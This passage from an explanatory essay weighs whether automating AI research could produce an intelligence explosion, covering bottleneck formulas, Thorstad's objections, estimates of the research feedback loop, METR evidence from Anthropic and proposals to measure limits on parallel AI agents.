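Before full automation, the remaining human work can hold back the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how much research would be possible with unlimited computing while people still do part of the work:

maximum research capacity = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers. α can be read as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ as how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If tasks can't replace one another at all, σ is 0 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. In that case, AI that does 90% of the tasks raises research capacity at most tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold increase.

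The formula shows why progress needs both kinds of improvement. More capable AI raises the limit, but a company needs more efficient AI, or more chips, to get near it. The paper compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers a company can run.

The limit also disappears as α approaches 1, which fits the findings of *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper combines two feedback loops, one in which progress in each field of research helps the others and one in which higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

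That is a good reply to the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks must prevent an explosion, but it doesn't answer Trammell's argument, because his ceiling applies even when AI does every task. He notes that earlier models left out parallelization technology, so a simulated explosion within six years can't show that enough of that technology would be available. The economic loop, however, gives AI a way to progress that doesn't depend on software alone, since higher revenue can pay for more chips and faster laboratories.

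### Thorstad's case against a singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the loop would be strong enough. He opposes the hypothesis that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its supporters don't have enough. Good ideas also tend to become harder to find, as they have in chip design.

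According to another *Summary* of the paper, his physical objections are that circuits need much more energy than they used to, chip factories have become extremely expensive, and the best transistors are only about ten atoms across. He also doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to the technology behind it.

The physical objections count heavily against a speed explosion but much less against a software explosion, which would use existing chips. Proponents also accept that ideas get harder to find, which β represents in the formula above. They disagree with Thorstad about whether a growing supply of AI researchers could more than make up for this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects AI research to get harder as well, but calls AI's potential to speed up research "the big unknown".

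The objection about proportion is harder to judge, because it depends on how one measures intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score, whatever its starting score. Exponential progress in efficiency would then raise the score only linearly. But the loop depends on how much each 6.5 points helps with research, and that gain could double a laboratory's output or hardly change it.

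Thorstad's argument is strongest against forecasts of vast superintelligence within months. It does not rule out AI speeding up research several times over, or an acceleration that ends after a few years.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

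- the return to research, or how much algorithms improve as research effort grows, which they put at about 1
- how much one more ECI point raises research effort, which nobody has measured well
- how many ECI points better algorithms add, which they put at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency

The product exceeds 1 if each point raises research effort by more than about 15%. To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model appeared, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic employees later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. The loop would therefore have to be more than one and a half times as strong to sustain itself.

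The threshold of 15% depends on the assumption that algorithms and research effort both triple each year. Other published estimates of algorithmic progress give different thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would already be enough, but that figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the employees overestimated their gains, and labour is only part of what research needs. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation organisation METR reported becoming 1.4 to two times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would need to be roughly four to seven times as strong.

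The writer Ramez Naam similarly estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the 15% threshold call their calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming. The loop also seems to be getting stronger, since newer models help with research much more than older ones did.

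### How an acceleration could stop

Even a loop that sustains itself for a while could eventually stop. Amdahl's law applies again if AI helps with only some of the algorithms that a model needs. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each take half the computing. If AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one, the whole becomes only about twice as efficient. They expect such temporary "growth spurts" where results are easy to check, as when an agent makes a program run faster on a chip. A program that already uses half of the chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

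*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples. The agents soon pick the apples within reach, and further progress depends on reaching higher branches. A more capable agent could reach more of those branches, but a thousand identical agents might only empty the lower ones sooner.

Some algorithms may also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which T is the computing used to train a model:

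capability = min(A, T) × T

As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms make the model more capable. Once A reaches T, they have no effect until the company uses more computing power. A software explosion on a fixed number of chips would then stop, however many researchers took part. Small experiments might also fail to show which ideas work at full scale.

Recent progress does seem to depend on scale in this way. By one estimate, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. The difference may partly reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies expected to have more chips every year and so had good reason to develop methods for larger models. Researchers who knew the number of chips would stay fixed might have found more improvements for the scale they had.

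### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR has since examined research at Anthropic and found that the pace of capability progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, according to *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026). This is an important change, because Anthropic had found no sustained doubling when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration that began in late 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

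This is better evidence of a working feedback loop than the number of agents or lines of code, because it concerns the models the research produced. But METR used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and the public report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

The finding also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because training computation at Anthropic was still growing, even though its growth hadn't accelerated. The test in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* requires progress to keep speeding up with a fixed number of people and chips. O'Shei expects the opposite, arguing that when engineers write and debug experiments in hours instead of days, more of them wait for computing time and for checks on the results.

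### Measuring the ceiling

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling with an experiment much like the one suggested earlier for λ. Larger and larger groups of AI agents would work on the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time. Keeping both fixed would separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of research over the years. Researchers could then find the number of agents beyond which extra ones mostly repeat work or get in one another's way, and test whether better coordination tools raise that number.

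He suggests using NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements have made its training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. If that rate applied throughout, the 33-fold gain took around 5,600 hours. A thousand agents working at human speed could do this in less than six hours if the work divided perfectly. If every improvement depended on the one before and only one agent could work on each, they would need all 5,600 hours.

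The truth is probably somewhere in between. Contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and different agents could test many of those ideas at once. The successful ideas may be harder to separate. Researchers could also study the ceiling by checking which of the 82 improvements work without the others. Those could have been discovered at the same time, whereas improvements that help only in combination probably had to come in sequence.

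METR has tested AI agents on this problem. It gave six models a highly optimised version of the program and let each spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. Each model worked independently, so the results don't show how progress changes with the size of a group.

The closest evidence on group size is in Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* Naam compares published experiments with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion, and finds that adding agents helps solve many problems faster but soon does little to help a group solve harder ones. The gains are far smaller than those models assume, even at 100 agents.

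Naam's comparison supports the idea of a ceiling, but it measures something different from Trammell's proposed test. A group that can't solve harder problems might still make faster progress on the many ordinary ones that AI research involves. Naam also extends his curves from small groups to a billion agents, far beyond the data, and better coordination could change the shape of those curves. Trammell wants to measure any such change because, in his model, it determines whether more parallel hardware can keep research accelerating.
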